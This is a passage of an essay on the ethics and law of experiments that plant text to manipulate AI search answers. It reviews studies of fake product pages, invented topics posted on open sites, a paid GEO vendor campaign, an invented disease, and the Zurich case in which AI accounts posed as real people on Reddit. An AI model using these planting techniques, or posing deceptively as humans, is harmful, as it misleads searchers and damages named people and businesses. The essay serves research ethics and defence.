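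Adding manipulation to the page raised the fake camera's recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent, while the rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9 per cent. These figures need careful reading because the questions named the domain, which Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge real users would be unlikely to do. Naming it guaranteed retrieval, but also suggested to the model that the user already took the fake camera seriously. As a result, the unknown camera was recommended in about a third of answers even before any manipulation, whereas the rate for an ordinary question would presumably have been close to zero.

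So the 59.4 per cent is a poor measure of how often shoppers would be misled. The rise of about 25 percentage points is a better one, because the questions named the domain both before and after the manipulation. But the rise might be smaller for ordinary questions, which would bring in more competing pages.

In another experiment, the team reduced this bias by using its own laboratory as the subject. The laboratory's website and its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, both already appeared in the top five results for its name. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that it was the only reliable source on their work, and then asked general questions about the laboratory. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated that the GitHub page was the most reliable source, and Perplexity and Bing Copilot often failed to cite the main website. A stranger who looked up the laboratory at that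 time could have received the same answer. The false claim was trivial and disadvantaged only the laboratory's own website, but few research questions can be tested with the researchers as the subject.

More recent evidence shows that a team's own pages do not fully contain an experiment. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages containing unguessable codes on two of their own domains between September and November 2026, and asked AI search services to report the codes. OpenAI's and xAI's services did not follow robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website should leave alone. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all answered one customer's question from a copy of a page fetched for another customer. After a page changed, OpenAI's service kept using the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's did so for a day or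 more.

A researcher therefore can't rely on robots.txt to keep a test page out of AI search, or assume that a page stops influencing answers once it is removed. Stored copies also make bystanders harder to count. An advantage of owning the site is that its log records everyone who loads a page, but it misses people whose answers came from a stored copy. In most cases this exposure should be tiny, because a stranger would still need to ask about an obscure page that nothing links to, though it would become serious if a test page started to rank.

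Chen, Canini and colleagues also showed that a test on one's own pages can be harmless. They wanted to learn what the services fetch, read and keep, and for that purpose a meaningless code works as well as a false claim. Their pages would not have deceived a stranger who received one.

### The live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone with no special access could get new text into AI answers. The team, based mainly at Fudan University, studied ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and Chinese products such as ByteDance's Doubao.

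The researchers first put 120 questions to each platform and recorded 17,211 citations. On each platform, the 20 most-cited websites supplied between 20.5 and 70.8 per cent of the citations, and many of those sites publish posts by anyone who opens an account. To find out how easy it was to post on such sites, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. This work misled nobody, but it took up the time of the people who run and moderate the sites.

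After that they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics at each of nine sites. The topics were an invented engineering concept for protecting fuel tanks in microgravity, an invented keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers. Every article contained made-up names and figures so that the team could recognise its own text in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article on the engineering concept, three had cited the keyboard articles, and three had cited the articles on programmers.

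Answers cited the team's text and repeated its invented details much more often on a subject that nobody else had written about. Counting from the day each platform first cited the text, 62.9 per cent of answers about the concept cited it and 32.2 per cent repeated one of its invented details. For the question about programmers, the figures were 18.8 and 3.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways at once, so they can't attribute the gap to competition alone. The result still poses a problem for anyone planning a live-web test, because the safest topic, one that no member of the public will ever ask about, is also the least like a real attack.

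The result with one invented concept might have been a fluke, so the team repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park. They published three posts on each and asked the platforms about them every day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers. Nine of the ten subjects appeared in at least one answer, and 32.4 per cent of all answers cited the posts. The tenth subject, a scented storage box, never appeared, apparently because the platforms misread its name.

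They also bought the service from a GEO vendor. They invented an imaging technique, approached the vendor as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and paid $14. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that already had a history of posts on unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that its answers had not included before the purchase. A single purchase on one topic, with one citation, shows that such a service can work but not how often it does.

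A live-web test can harm nearly everyone a search experiment can reach, though the risk to searchers depends heavily on the topic. Few people will have asked about microgravity fuel tanks, but people do ask whether AI will replace junior programmers, and some of them may be deciding on a career. The articles cited an invented research firm for the claim that AI already did 91.3 per cent of junior developers' tasks by itself. Liu and colleagues measured citations, not readers, so nobody knows how many members of the public saw this figure.

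In another experiment, they published one favourable and one unfavourable article about each of five real travel destinations, on different sites, to find out which site's text would reach AI answers first. The unfavourable articles included claims about pollution and poor restaurant hygiene. Hotels and restaurants in those places had not agreed to take part, and one discouraging answer could matter to those in a little-visited destination.

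The team also could not end its tests at will. It deleted the 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the ones on the invented concept over the next four days. The vendor's posts were on accounts the team did not control.

### What each setting leaves unmeasured

The studies differ mainly in which steps of an attack they observed and which they supplied themselves.

| Study | Page stays online and enters the index | Product retrieves the page | Answer changes |
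|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | Assumed | Assumed | Measured with real pages and two models |
| SearchGEO | Assumed | Assumed | Measured with 13 models |
| Deep-research interception | Assumed | Measured | Measured with three open-source agents |
| ETH Zurich cameras | Real pages on the team's own site | Arranged by naming the site | Measured in a real product |
| Fudan live-web tests | Measured | Measured | Measured as citations and repeated details |

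Multiplying an attack's average success rate by an average retrieval rate is not a reliable way to estimate how often it would work on a live product. If a planted page reached the search results half the time, this method would reduce SearchGEO's 31.4 per cent to about 16. But no single correction works for every question, since the Fudan team's results suggest that retrieval is easy for an unknown subject and much harder for one that many pages already cover. The pages a product retrieves may also be the ones the model is most likely to accept, for example because they fit the question well, and multiplying the two averages would then give the wrong answer.

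Live-web tests show whether an attack worked, but often not why it failed. DeepSeek cited none of the 27 articles in the first week and none of the posts on the ten further subjects. It may not have indexed those sites, or it may have found the posts and rejected them. A company that took this result as evidence of a good defence could be badly mistaken. In a sandbox, the researchers could have given the posts to the model directly and seen whether it rejected them.

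The live-web tests are also less realistic than they look as tests of what a platform recommends, because a platform can cite an article without recommending the product it describes. Liu and colleagues say that they did not show reliable control over answers or recommendations. Once a platform had begun to cite the articles on the invented keyboard, 36.4 per cent of its answers cited them, but only 4.7 per cent repeated any of their distinctive claims. The sandboxes measured persuasion well but retrieval badly or not at all, and the Fudan tests did roughly the reverse.

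This suggests dividing the work between settings. A team can test whether new posts reach AI answers by publishing true or meaningless text that contains a distinctive phrase, as Chen, Canini and colleagues did on their own domains. It can test whether a persuasive falsehood changes the answer by giving the falsehood to the model in a sandbox. The harmless text should match the harmful text in subject, length and format, because all three affect retrieval. This approach would avoid exposing searchers to the falsehood. The combined estimate would be rougher than one from a full public attack, but good enough for many purposes.

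### When a more exposed test is justified

A reasonable rule is that a team should move to a more exposed setting only when its question can't be answered in a less exposed one, and should test only the unanswered part there. Meeting this rule isn't enough to justify a live-web test, since some questions that need one aren't worth it.

SIREN and SearchGEO easily satisfy the rule because both study how models respond to text they have already been given. Publishing that text would have made the studies more dangerous and their results noisier. Following the rule also limits the conclusions the studies can support. SearchGEO's results can help a company choose between models, but they can't be used to estimate how many of its customers will encounter a planted page.

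The ETH Zurich camera study also passes. Nestaas and colleagues wanted to know whether products then on sale were open to manipulation, and they had no private copy of Bing Copilot to test. Another part of their study tested whether models could be manipulated into choosing one news plug-in (an add-on that fetches information) over another. That test did not need a public page, so they ran it locally. They used the names of real broadcasters such as the BBC and CNN in the local test and promoted invented products in public, which follows the rule's recommendation to keep riskier names in the less exposed setting.

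Zhang and colleagues stopped earlier than the rule required. A sandbox could not show whether the deep-research products of OpenAI and Google were vulnerable to their attack, and they chose not to test this on real websites because planting the text there would pollute public information. Instead, they counted how often the two products already cited user-written pages. These pages supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations in Google's reports and 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's. The count did no harm to the public, and it suggests that Google's product is more exposed. The figures are only a lower limit, because a product may read pages it doesn't cite.

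The researchers' decision not to test on the live web seems right for false text, but a ban on all live-web measurement would be too strict. A truthful comment containing an unusual phrase could have shown whether the products pick up new comments. The researchers' experience also weakens the argument that people will ignore a risk until someone demonstrates it in public. After they released a draft based on sandboxed tests, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that manipulators were already targeting their community, and changed how they moderated. The researchers then put 460 questions about supplements through their sandbox, an experiment nobody should run on the live web, and in 10 per cent of cases the agent's report named a compound that does not exist.

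The Fudan study's central question, whether ordinary posts reach AI answers within days, justified a test on the live web, though the study's other parts need to be judged separately. A sandbox test would have required assuming the answer, and a test on the team's own site would probably have given the wrong one. In one comparison, the researchers put 40 posts on a website they hosted, and no platform cited any of them within a week, whereas a few articles on popular sites were enough to reach AI answers.

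The ten-topic replication is also justified, because its 30 additional posts about harmless inventions made the result usefully more certain. Nine successes out of ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 98 per cent for the success rate, so the team could say that the method works for most subjects of this kind, not just that it had worked once. The test of what happens after deletion is also easy to accept, since it reused articles that were already online.

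The travel experiment was not justified in making claims about real restaurants. The researchers chose little-known places so that few other pages would compete with theirs, but an invented place would have had no competing pages. Their own replication used an invented theme park, which five platforms cited. They could also have used invented places to compare publishing sites.

A test of whether more posts bring more citations fails for another reason. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles on each of six invented technologies, 53 in all. Citations rose from 24 for the technology with one article to 128 for the one with 20. But each number of articles was tested on a different technology, so the rise could partly reflect the topics, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The rule requires that the more exposed setting can answer the question, which it could not do with this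 design. A reviewer could have identified the flaw before any articles were published.

The $14 purchase is the hardest case. No sandbox can show what a vendor delivers, and the team's survey of 13 providers had produced only advertising claims. The team's own experiments had already established that platforms cite posts on these sites, but the purchase also showed the price, the speed and the use of established accounts, which matter to anyone who has to detect such campaigns. However, the researchers paid a business that sells manipulation and caused 13 false posts that they could not delete themselves. One purchase on a harmless invented topic seems barely defensible. Repeating it to estimate a success rate would need a much better reason.

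A team can get around this rule by wording its question so that only a live-web test can answer it, for example by asking whether the attack works on the real web. A reviewer should therefore ask who would act differently depending on the answer. An AI search company deciding how far to trust new posts on open publishing sites needs to know how quickly its product picks them up, which it can learn only from live-web data. If the company would add the same filter whether the attack worked on 20 or 60 per cent of real searches, the sandbox results are already enough for its decision.

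## Permission: companies, users, website owners and the law

A team that tests on a live product or public website has to work out whose permission to seek. Up to four parties are involved: the search company, the people who use its product, the owners of the sites where the team places text, and any person or business that the text names. Permission from one doesn't cover the others, though researchers often treat it as if it did. For example, a search company can't agree on a restaurant's behalf to a page that insults its food, and the owners of a forum that lets anyone post haven't agreed to host deceptive text.

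### Four permissions

The search company can permit the use of its product. A team can ask for permission directly, or may already have it under the rules of a bug-bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and often pays them. The rules need careful reading because some programmes exclude misleading answers, which are the main thing a search test produces. If the company refuses, or if telling it about the test would spoil the result, the team can use ordinary customer access sparingly or test in a sandbox built from open-source software.

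Users can give permission only if the team knows who they are. Volunteers in a laboratory can sign a consent form, but a stranger who types a question into a search box can't. The search company's terms, which the stranger accepted, don't cover an outside team's experiment. The best alternative is to make permission unnecessary, either by testing questions that nobody else will ask or by publishing text that would not mislead anyone who came across it.

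Permission from the host website is usually easy to request, but researchers often skip it. On a large platform, both the company and the volunteers who moderate a forum may have rules. Telling the moderators seldom spoils a search test, because the test measures how the search engine handles the text, though it would spoil a test of whether moderators remove the text. Following a site's rules without asking is a weaker substitute for permission. Liu and colleagues tried to keep their public posts within each platform's policies, but did not claim that any platform had endorsed their work. Posting the text on the team's own website is a safer substitute.

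People and businesses named in the text are the easiest to ask for permission, since the research team chose them and knows how to reach them. The team can avoid asking by inventing a name and checking that nobody real has it, or by writing about itself, as Nestaas and colleagues did with their laboratory. Publishing a false and damaging claim about a real business on a public page always requires that business's agreement.

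### What USENIX expects of a live test

Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that the US Department of Homeland Security has archived *The Menlo Report* without naming a replacement. Conference rules have therefore become more important. USENIX has the most detailed rules on live systems, and they do not forbid testing without consent.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX told researchers to analyse, before starting, how a test could harm the company and the service's ordinary users. They should reduce even small risks, even if that requires a more difficult method. The paper should explain why the test was necessary, which risks remained and why the team could not remove them. Researchers cannot justify a test merely by citing a similar earlier experiment, because that experiment may already have provided most of the benefit, while repeating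 it would expose people to the same risk again.

The guidelines also recommend running smaller experiments. Cutting a test from 400 questions to 100 reduces the load on the service by three-quarters but roughly doubles the margin of error, from about five percentage points to about ten. If the company would act on any success rate above 20 per cent and the attack succeeds half the time, the smaller test is precise enough.

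The conference has slightly changed its position on terms of service. In 2025, USENIX said that a team breaking a service's terms should justify this in the paper. For 2026, it asks the team to have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, but accepts that the team may wish to leave out some or all of the details. That is understandable, since a company's lawyers could use a published justification as a signed admission, but it makes the decision harder for readers to check.

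USENIX expects researchers who deceive participants to consider whether the deception is necessary and, in general, to debrief people afterwards, even if the deception was mild. Debriefing means telling participants what really happened and why. A team testing a search system can debrief forum moderators or a business it named. It usually can't debrief searchers, because it doesn't know who they are, and a notice on the test page won't reach someone who only read the AI answer. A team that can't debrief people therefore has a strong reason not to publish anything that would require debriefing.

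The guidelines also explicitly call it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it, so a paragraph of lessons learned does not excuse a harm the team foresaw.

USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix for the 2027 conference, but it strongly encourages one and refers researchers to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of each paper and can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

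### Testing a company that would refuse

The main argument for testing without the company's consent is that requiring consent would let companies control what the public learns about them. A company could refuse any audit likely to embarrass it, or agree and then treat the test pages differently from everyone else's. Even an audit the company welcomes may be lenient. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, cite earlier work suggesting that platforms have an incentive to choose auditors whose benchmarks suit them.

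Companies have used their terms of service against researchers. In August 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising with a browser extension. Volunteers had installed the extension to share the adverts they saw, but Facebook had not agreed to the collection. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, including that of advertisers who had not consented, so the dispute also involved third parties.

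The argument against testing without consent starts with the users, who didn't choose the risk, gain little from the study as individuals, and can't withdraw from it. A researcher who thinks the risk is small may be right, but also has the most to gain from that judgment.

These arguments concern different permissions, so both can be right. A company's power to suppress an audit is a good reason to proceed without its consent, but it doesn't justify misleading users or proceeding without their consent, because users can't block the audit and have no product to protect. The same is true of forum moderators and named businesses.

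Under the Common Rule, the American rules on human-subjects research, an ethics board may waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and would not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform participants afterwards. Many search tests fall outside the Common Rule, but a team can adopt these conditions anyway.

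A team can meet both arguments by keeping the risk to users so low that few would object if they knew, getting permission from the host site, and replacing real names with invented ones. The company could then no longer veto the test, but somebody outside the team should still be able to stop it. Liu's invented fuel-tank concept would probably meet the condition on user risk, but the unfavourable articles about real travel destinations would fail because they use real names.

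### The Reddit persuasion experiment

In the University of Zurich case, a research team treated the importance of its question as a substitute for permission. The researchers wanted to know how well AI could change people's minds, and they chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

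Some accounts posed as rape survivors or as Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A separate AI system guessed users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their posting histories so that the replies could be tailored to them. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

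The university's ethics committee had seen the plan and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

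The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also covers this comparison. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The lead researcher received a warning, and the team apologised, abandoned publication and stopped using the data. Swissinfo reported that Blonski, Zurich's data protection commissioner, was concerned that the profiling might have violated data protection law. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

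The closest parallel is a search test that plants text on a forum. The forum's rules still apply, moderators still spend time on the posts, and readers still expect to be talking to a person, whether the researcher is studying those readers or a search engine. The moderators' point about OpenAI's design also applies, because a team that could have used a sandbox will have trouble explaining why it did not.

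In other respects, the Reddit experiment was worse than most search tests. It measured changes in people's opinions, targeted individuals and used guesses about their sensitive personal details. A search test can avoid all of this and try to keep people from reading its pages. But the Zurich team knew which users it had replied to and could have sent each of them an explanation, which a search team usually can't do if its page reaches the public.

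### The deceptive Linux patches

Linux is the open-source operating-system core that runs most web servers and, in modified form, Android phones. Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers review it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted four patches that looked helpful but were meant to introduce weaknesses, to test whether maintainers would notice. One patch turned out to be valid, and none got past review, according to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

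The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, accepted the paper. Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers then wrote to the conference's chairs that the study appeared to be an experiment on open-source developers (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the university's ethics board had decided during peer review that the study was not human-subjects research.

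This became a public scandal in April 2021, when another Minnesota project submitted poor-quality patches. The university says it sent them in good faith, but the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman no longer believed that and banned the whole university from contributing. Linux developers then had to re-examine 435 earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Reviewing the four deceptive patches took little work compared with checking whether the university's other contributions could be trusted.

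The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, conceded that the team should have found a way to consult the developers and get permission. The team had not asked because maintainers who knew of the study would have been looking out for bad patches. The conference, IEEE S&P, told attendees that it would have an ethics review board the following year.

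Lu's reason for not asking is a real difficulty, and search researchers face it too. Readers argued about it in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux advisory board's findings. One reader thought critics were exaggerating trivial time-wasting, and compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior authorises those emails and that employees have normally accepted such monitoring as part of the job. This suggests that a team could ask permission from one or two people with authority over the system without telling the reviewers. For a forum test, that might be a senior moderator, and for a product test, a company's security lead who does not run the ranking team.

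The Linux case, like a search test, exploited a system that relies on contributions from strangers. It also created work for people it was not studying, including 85 developers whom the advisory board thanked for re-checking code. If a search team's planted posts were discovered, the forum could similarly come to distrust everything from the team's university.

A search company is a less sympathetic victim than the Linux reviewers. It has paid staff, earns money from the product and already expects manipulation on a huge scale, whereas one Linux reviewer had tried to mentor the supposed newcomer behind the patches. But Linux's review stage gave the researchers a chance to withdraw a bad patch before it reached users. The case for caution is stronger on the live web, where a search engine can index a page and use it to answer a stranger's query without warning the researchers.

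### Volunteers and a manipulated ranking

Rezk and colleagues approached deception very differently. In late 2025, they held three workshops in Glasgow with 21 volunteers, who gave written consent, could leave at any time and received £40 each. The volunteers used a search engine that ran locally on a saved copy of Wikipedia. After comparing an older keyword-based ranker with a newer neural one, they searched for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had altered the title and snippet of one unrelated biography, which lifted it from 17th place into the top five.

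The volunteers knew they were auditing a search engine but not that somebody had tampered with it. At first they accepted the results as genuine, and none questioned the biography until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. The researchers then revealed the manipulation. Nobody reported distress.

The workshops weaken the claim that consent ruins this kind of experiment, because people can agree to take part without knowing which result is false. The volunteers had come to look for problems, so they were probably more alert than ordinary searchers, which makes their failure to notice more striking. But a test of 21 people recruited through a university, using a single altered result, can't provide a reliable detection rate. The workshops also couldn't show whether a commercial search engine would have ranked the altered page so highly, because they measured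 only what people notice.

The study handled users' permission well and was designed so that it didn't need permission from the company or the host site. It did less for the person whose biography it altered, a real, living entertainer. Rezk and colleagues do not report getting her permission, although they name her in the paper. The harm is probably negligible, since the false text never appeared online and only linked her to a painkiller. Using a biography of an invented person would have avoided the question with almost no extra work.

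### Computer-misuse law

Legal risk depends on what the team does and where, so a general account can't replace legal advice. Querying a public search product is seldom a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The law is less clear about planting text to distort the product's output, because lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws to address break-ins and sabotage.

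The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access by entering areas that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Court did not settle whether a written policy alone can put an area off limits. A federal trial court had considered a similar question in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. It concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, though its ruling does not bind other courts.

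The Act also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. A prosecutor could try to apply this provision to a planted page, but the argument looks weak when the search company's own crawler collected the page.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is less favourable to researchers. Besides unauthorised access, it covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data held in a computer, which is close to the aim of a manipulation test. The person must know that the act is unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a man had bombarded a former employer with emails, the High Court held that someone who runs an email system normally consents to receiving email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a search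 company that crawls the web consents to collecting ordinary pages, and perhaps even bad ones, but a flood of generated pages meant to overwhelm its index might go beyond that consent.

In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise both illegal access that breaches a security measure and serious interference with a system, at least in cases that are not minor. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding as its articles are, state that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. The directive sets a minimum, so national laws can be stricter.

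### Promises and legal rights

A promise not to prosecute is much weaker than a right to carry out the research, though researchers often call any protection a "safe harbour".

| Protection | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department charging policy | Promise by federal prosecutors | State charges and private lawsuits |
| Company's published safe harbour | Promise, which may also count as authorisation | Claims by users, host sites and people named |
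| Belgian exemption for vulnerability research | Legal right, if the researcher meets its conditions | Other countries' laws |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Legal right for approved researchers to obtain data | No right to publish test pages |

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must be testing for a security flaw, design the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and use the results mainly to improve security. A team that queries a product about harmless pages the team created has a good argument that it qualifies, but a team that publishes false health advice has almost none, whatever its motives. The department can change its policy at any time, and a company can still sue under the Act if it meets certain conditions, most commonly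 by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The British Act has long lacked a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on one. His statement has no legal force, so a team should check whether Parliament has enacted a defence before relying on one. Prosecutors in England and Wales must consider whether a case is in the public interest, which probably helps honest researchers but doesn't guarantee that they won't be prosecuted.

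In Belgium, a researcher commits no offence by looking for a vulnerability without permission, provided that they have no intent to harm, do only what is necessary, and promptly report the result to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They must also get the centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. Lawmakers designed these rules for flaws in a particular organisation's system, and it is unclear whether a search engine's tendency to rely on persuasive pages counts as such a flaw.

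The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. These data could reduce the need for live tests, for example by showing how often a search engine displays newly published forum posts. The Act does not authorise anyone to add posts of their own.

### Contracts and false claims

Breaking a product's terms may be a breach of contract even when it isn't a crime. The usual consequence is a closed account, which can end a study halfway through. A company can also sue, though it may struggle to prove a loss from a few hundred queries. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research on hate speech, partly for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the organisation for its speech, and X appealed. Even a defendant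 who wins may spend a year and a great deal of money on the case.

Laws on false advertising mostly apply to people with something to sell. The American Lanham Act covers false statements in commercial advertising or promotion, while the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 regulate traders. These laws probably don't cover a university team that praises an invented camera. They could cover a researcher who also sells GEO services, especially if the test page promotes a client, or a vendor hired to post false reviews.

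Defamation law is the greater danger for academics, because it does not require a commercial motive. American law generally protects speakers by requiring public figures to prove that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But this does little to protect researchers who invent a claim for an experiment, because they know it is false.

In England and Wales, a claim under the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. A planted page that hardly anyone reads may not cause that much harm, but it could if an AI search product repeats it to a hotel's potential customers. The Act protects peer-reviewed statements in academic journals if they are published without malice, which would help with the paper about the experiment but not with the planted page. Defamation law varies across the EU and is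 partly criminal in some member states. Germany's criminal code, for instance, punishes knowingly spreading a falsehood likely to damage someone's reputation or credit.

If the text names a living person, data protection law may also apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart treat false information about an identifiable person as personal data, and both require personal data to be accurate. Both make some allowances for research and academic expression, but a team would struggle to explain why its experiment needed an untrue statement about a real person when it could have used a fictional person.

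## Limits on the content a generator may produce, and cleaning it up

Inventing every name in a test page removes much of the legal risk, because nobody can defame a fictional person, but a reader can still act on false medical advice in the page. A team therefore also has to limit the topics its generator covers, the claims in the text, where the text appears and how long it stays there. A Swedish experiment with an invented disease had only some of these limits.

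### The invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a disease called bixonimania. It supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The team described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed.

In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained why she invented the disease. She had been teaching students how language models work, and found that few of them, or even of the people working in AI, understood how companies build the models. She wanted an example she could trace from a web page to a chatbot's answer, and chose a medical one because most of her students were in medicine, psychology or other health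 fields.

Chatbots soon described bixonimania, the invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes their answers, based on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker that *Nature* published in April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini blamed it on excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026), Perplexity put the rate at one person in 90,000, a figure the team had invented for its first paper.

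Some of these answers followed questions that named the disease, and others followed questions about symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström said that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, then the fake disease, bixonimania, once she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

The first paper went online on 26 April 2024. Companies usually need months to train a model on newly collected pages, so a product that repeated the story in April had most likely found it by searching the web. The experiment was therefore better evidence about AI search than about training data, the subject Osmanovic Thunström had set out to explain.

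The team consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the damage, and filled the papers with jokes as a warning. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "the Lying Loser", and his university does not exist. In the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), the team credited its funding to a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and three times described the participants as "made-up".

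Those clues should stop anyone who reads the whole paper, but the people most at risk were chatbot users, who would never open it. Neither abstract contains a plain warning. The clearest error in the abstract of the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), is that the wavelengths it gives for blue light actually run from green to red. The second paper's abstract reports a randomised trial with a highly significant result, and few patients would catch its clues, such as skin types "Q and Z" on a scale that runs from I to VI.

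The second paper also contains false claims that aren't jokes. The team claimed approval from an ethics board and consent from participants who did not exist. Three of the references attribute articles about bixonimania to real dermatology journals, which cannot have published them.

In November 2024, three dermatologists in India published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) in the journal *Cureus*. The study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes presented bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. The journal's editor retracted the study on 30 March 2026, citing three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The dermatologists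 disagreed with the retraction (*Retraction*, 2026).

They should have read what they cited. But the retraction also discredited a study that 250 patients had given their time to, and those patients had no part in the mistake or the experiment.

Preprints.org withdrew the second paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature*'s article and 23 months after posting it. The team knew for most of those 23 months that chatbots were repeating the story.

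The experiment gave a wide audience a memorable and accurate warning, and the risk to any one patient was probably small. Still, someone with a real eye infection could have blamed screen use and put off seeing a doctor. An invented beetle or village would have shown students just as well how text gets from a web page to a chatbot, and the team could have tested false medical advice in a sandbox. A public, scientific-looking paper was necessary only to show that human researchers would cite it, which was not the question Osmanovic Thunström started with.

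### What a team can limit

A rule such as "no harmful content" is too vague to check before publication. Setting separate limits is easier, since each one protects different people and removes different things from the results.

| Limit on | Harm it reduces | Cost to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bad decisions about health, money or safety | Results may not apply to the excluded subjects |
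| Names | Damage to real people and businesses | Models may treat unknown names differently |
| Claims | Readers acting on a falsehood | A trivial claim can't show whether a model would accept a dangerous one |
| Instructions | Readers or AI agents following an order | Leaves out one type of attack |
| Volume | Work for moderators, clutter in search results | Can't show what repetition adds |
| Placement | Disruption of communities and permanent records | May exclude the sites that AI search relies on most |
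| Lifetime | Exposure after the test has served its purpose | Slow products may look resistant |

Limiting the subjects that planted pages cover can distort a result considerably. In the SearchGEO sandbox, Chen and colleagues planted pages on four subjects, and the attacks worked much better on some than on others. The table gives the success rate across all 13 models, first for all six kinds of manipulation together and then for the most successful kind, in which the planted pages cited one another.

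| Subject | All kinds of manipulation | Pages citing one another |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer technology | 22.0% | 65.7% |
| Law | 19.3% | 42.0% |
| Health | 6.9% | 23.1% |
| Finance | 5.2% | 18.2% |

If a team tested only consumer technology because it was the safest subject, then applied its result to finance, it would overstate the danger about fourfold. Part of the gap may come from the particular questions, since there were only 11 for each subject. Even so, a team that tests only some subjects should draw conclusions only about those.

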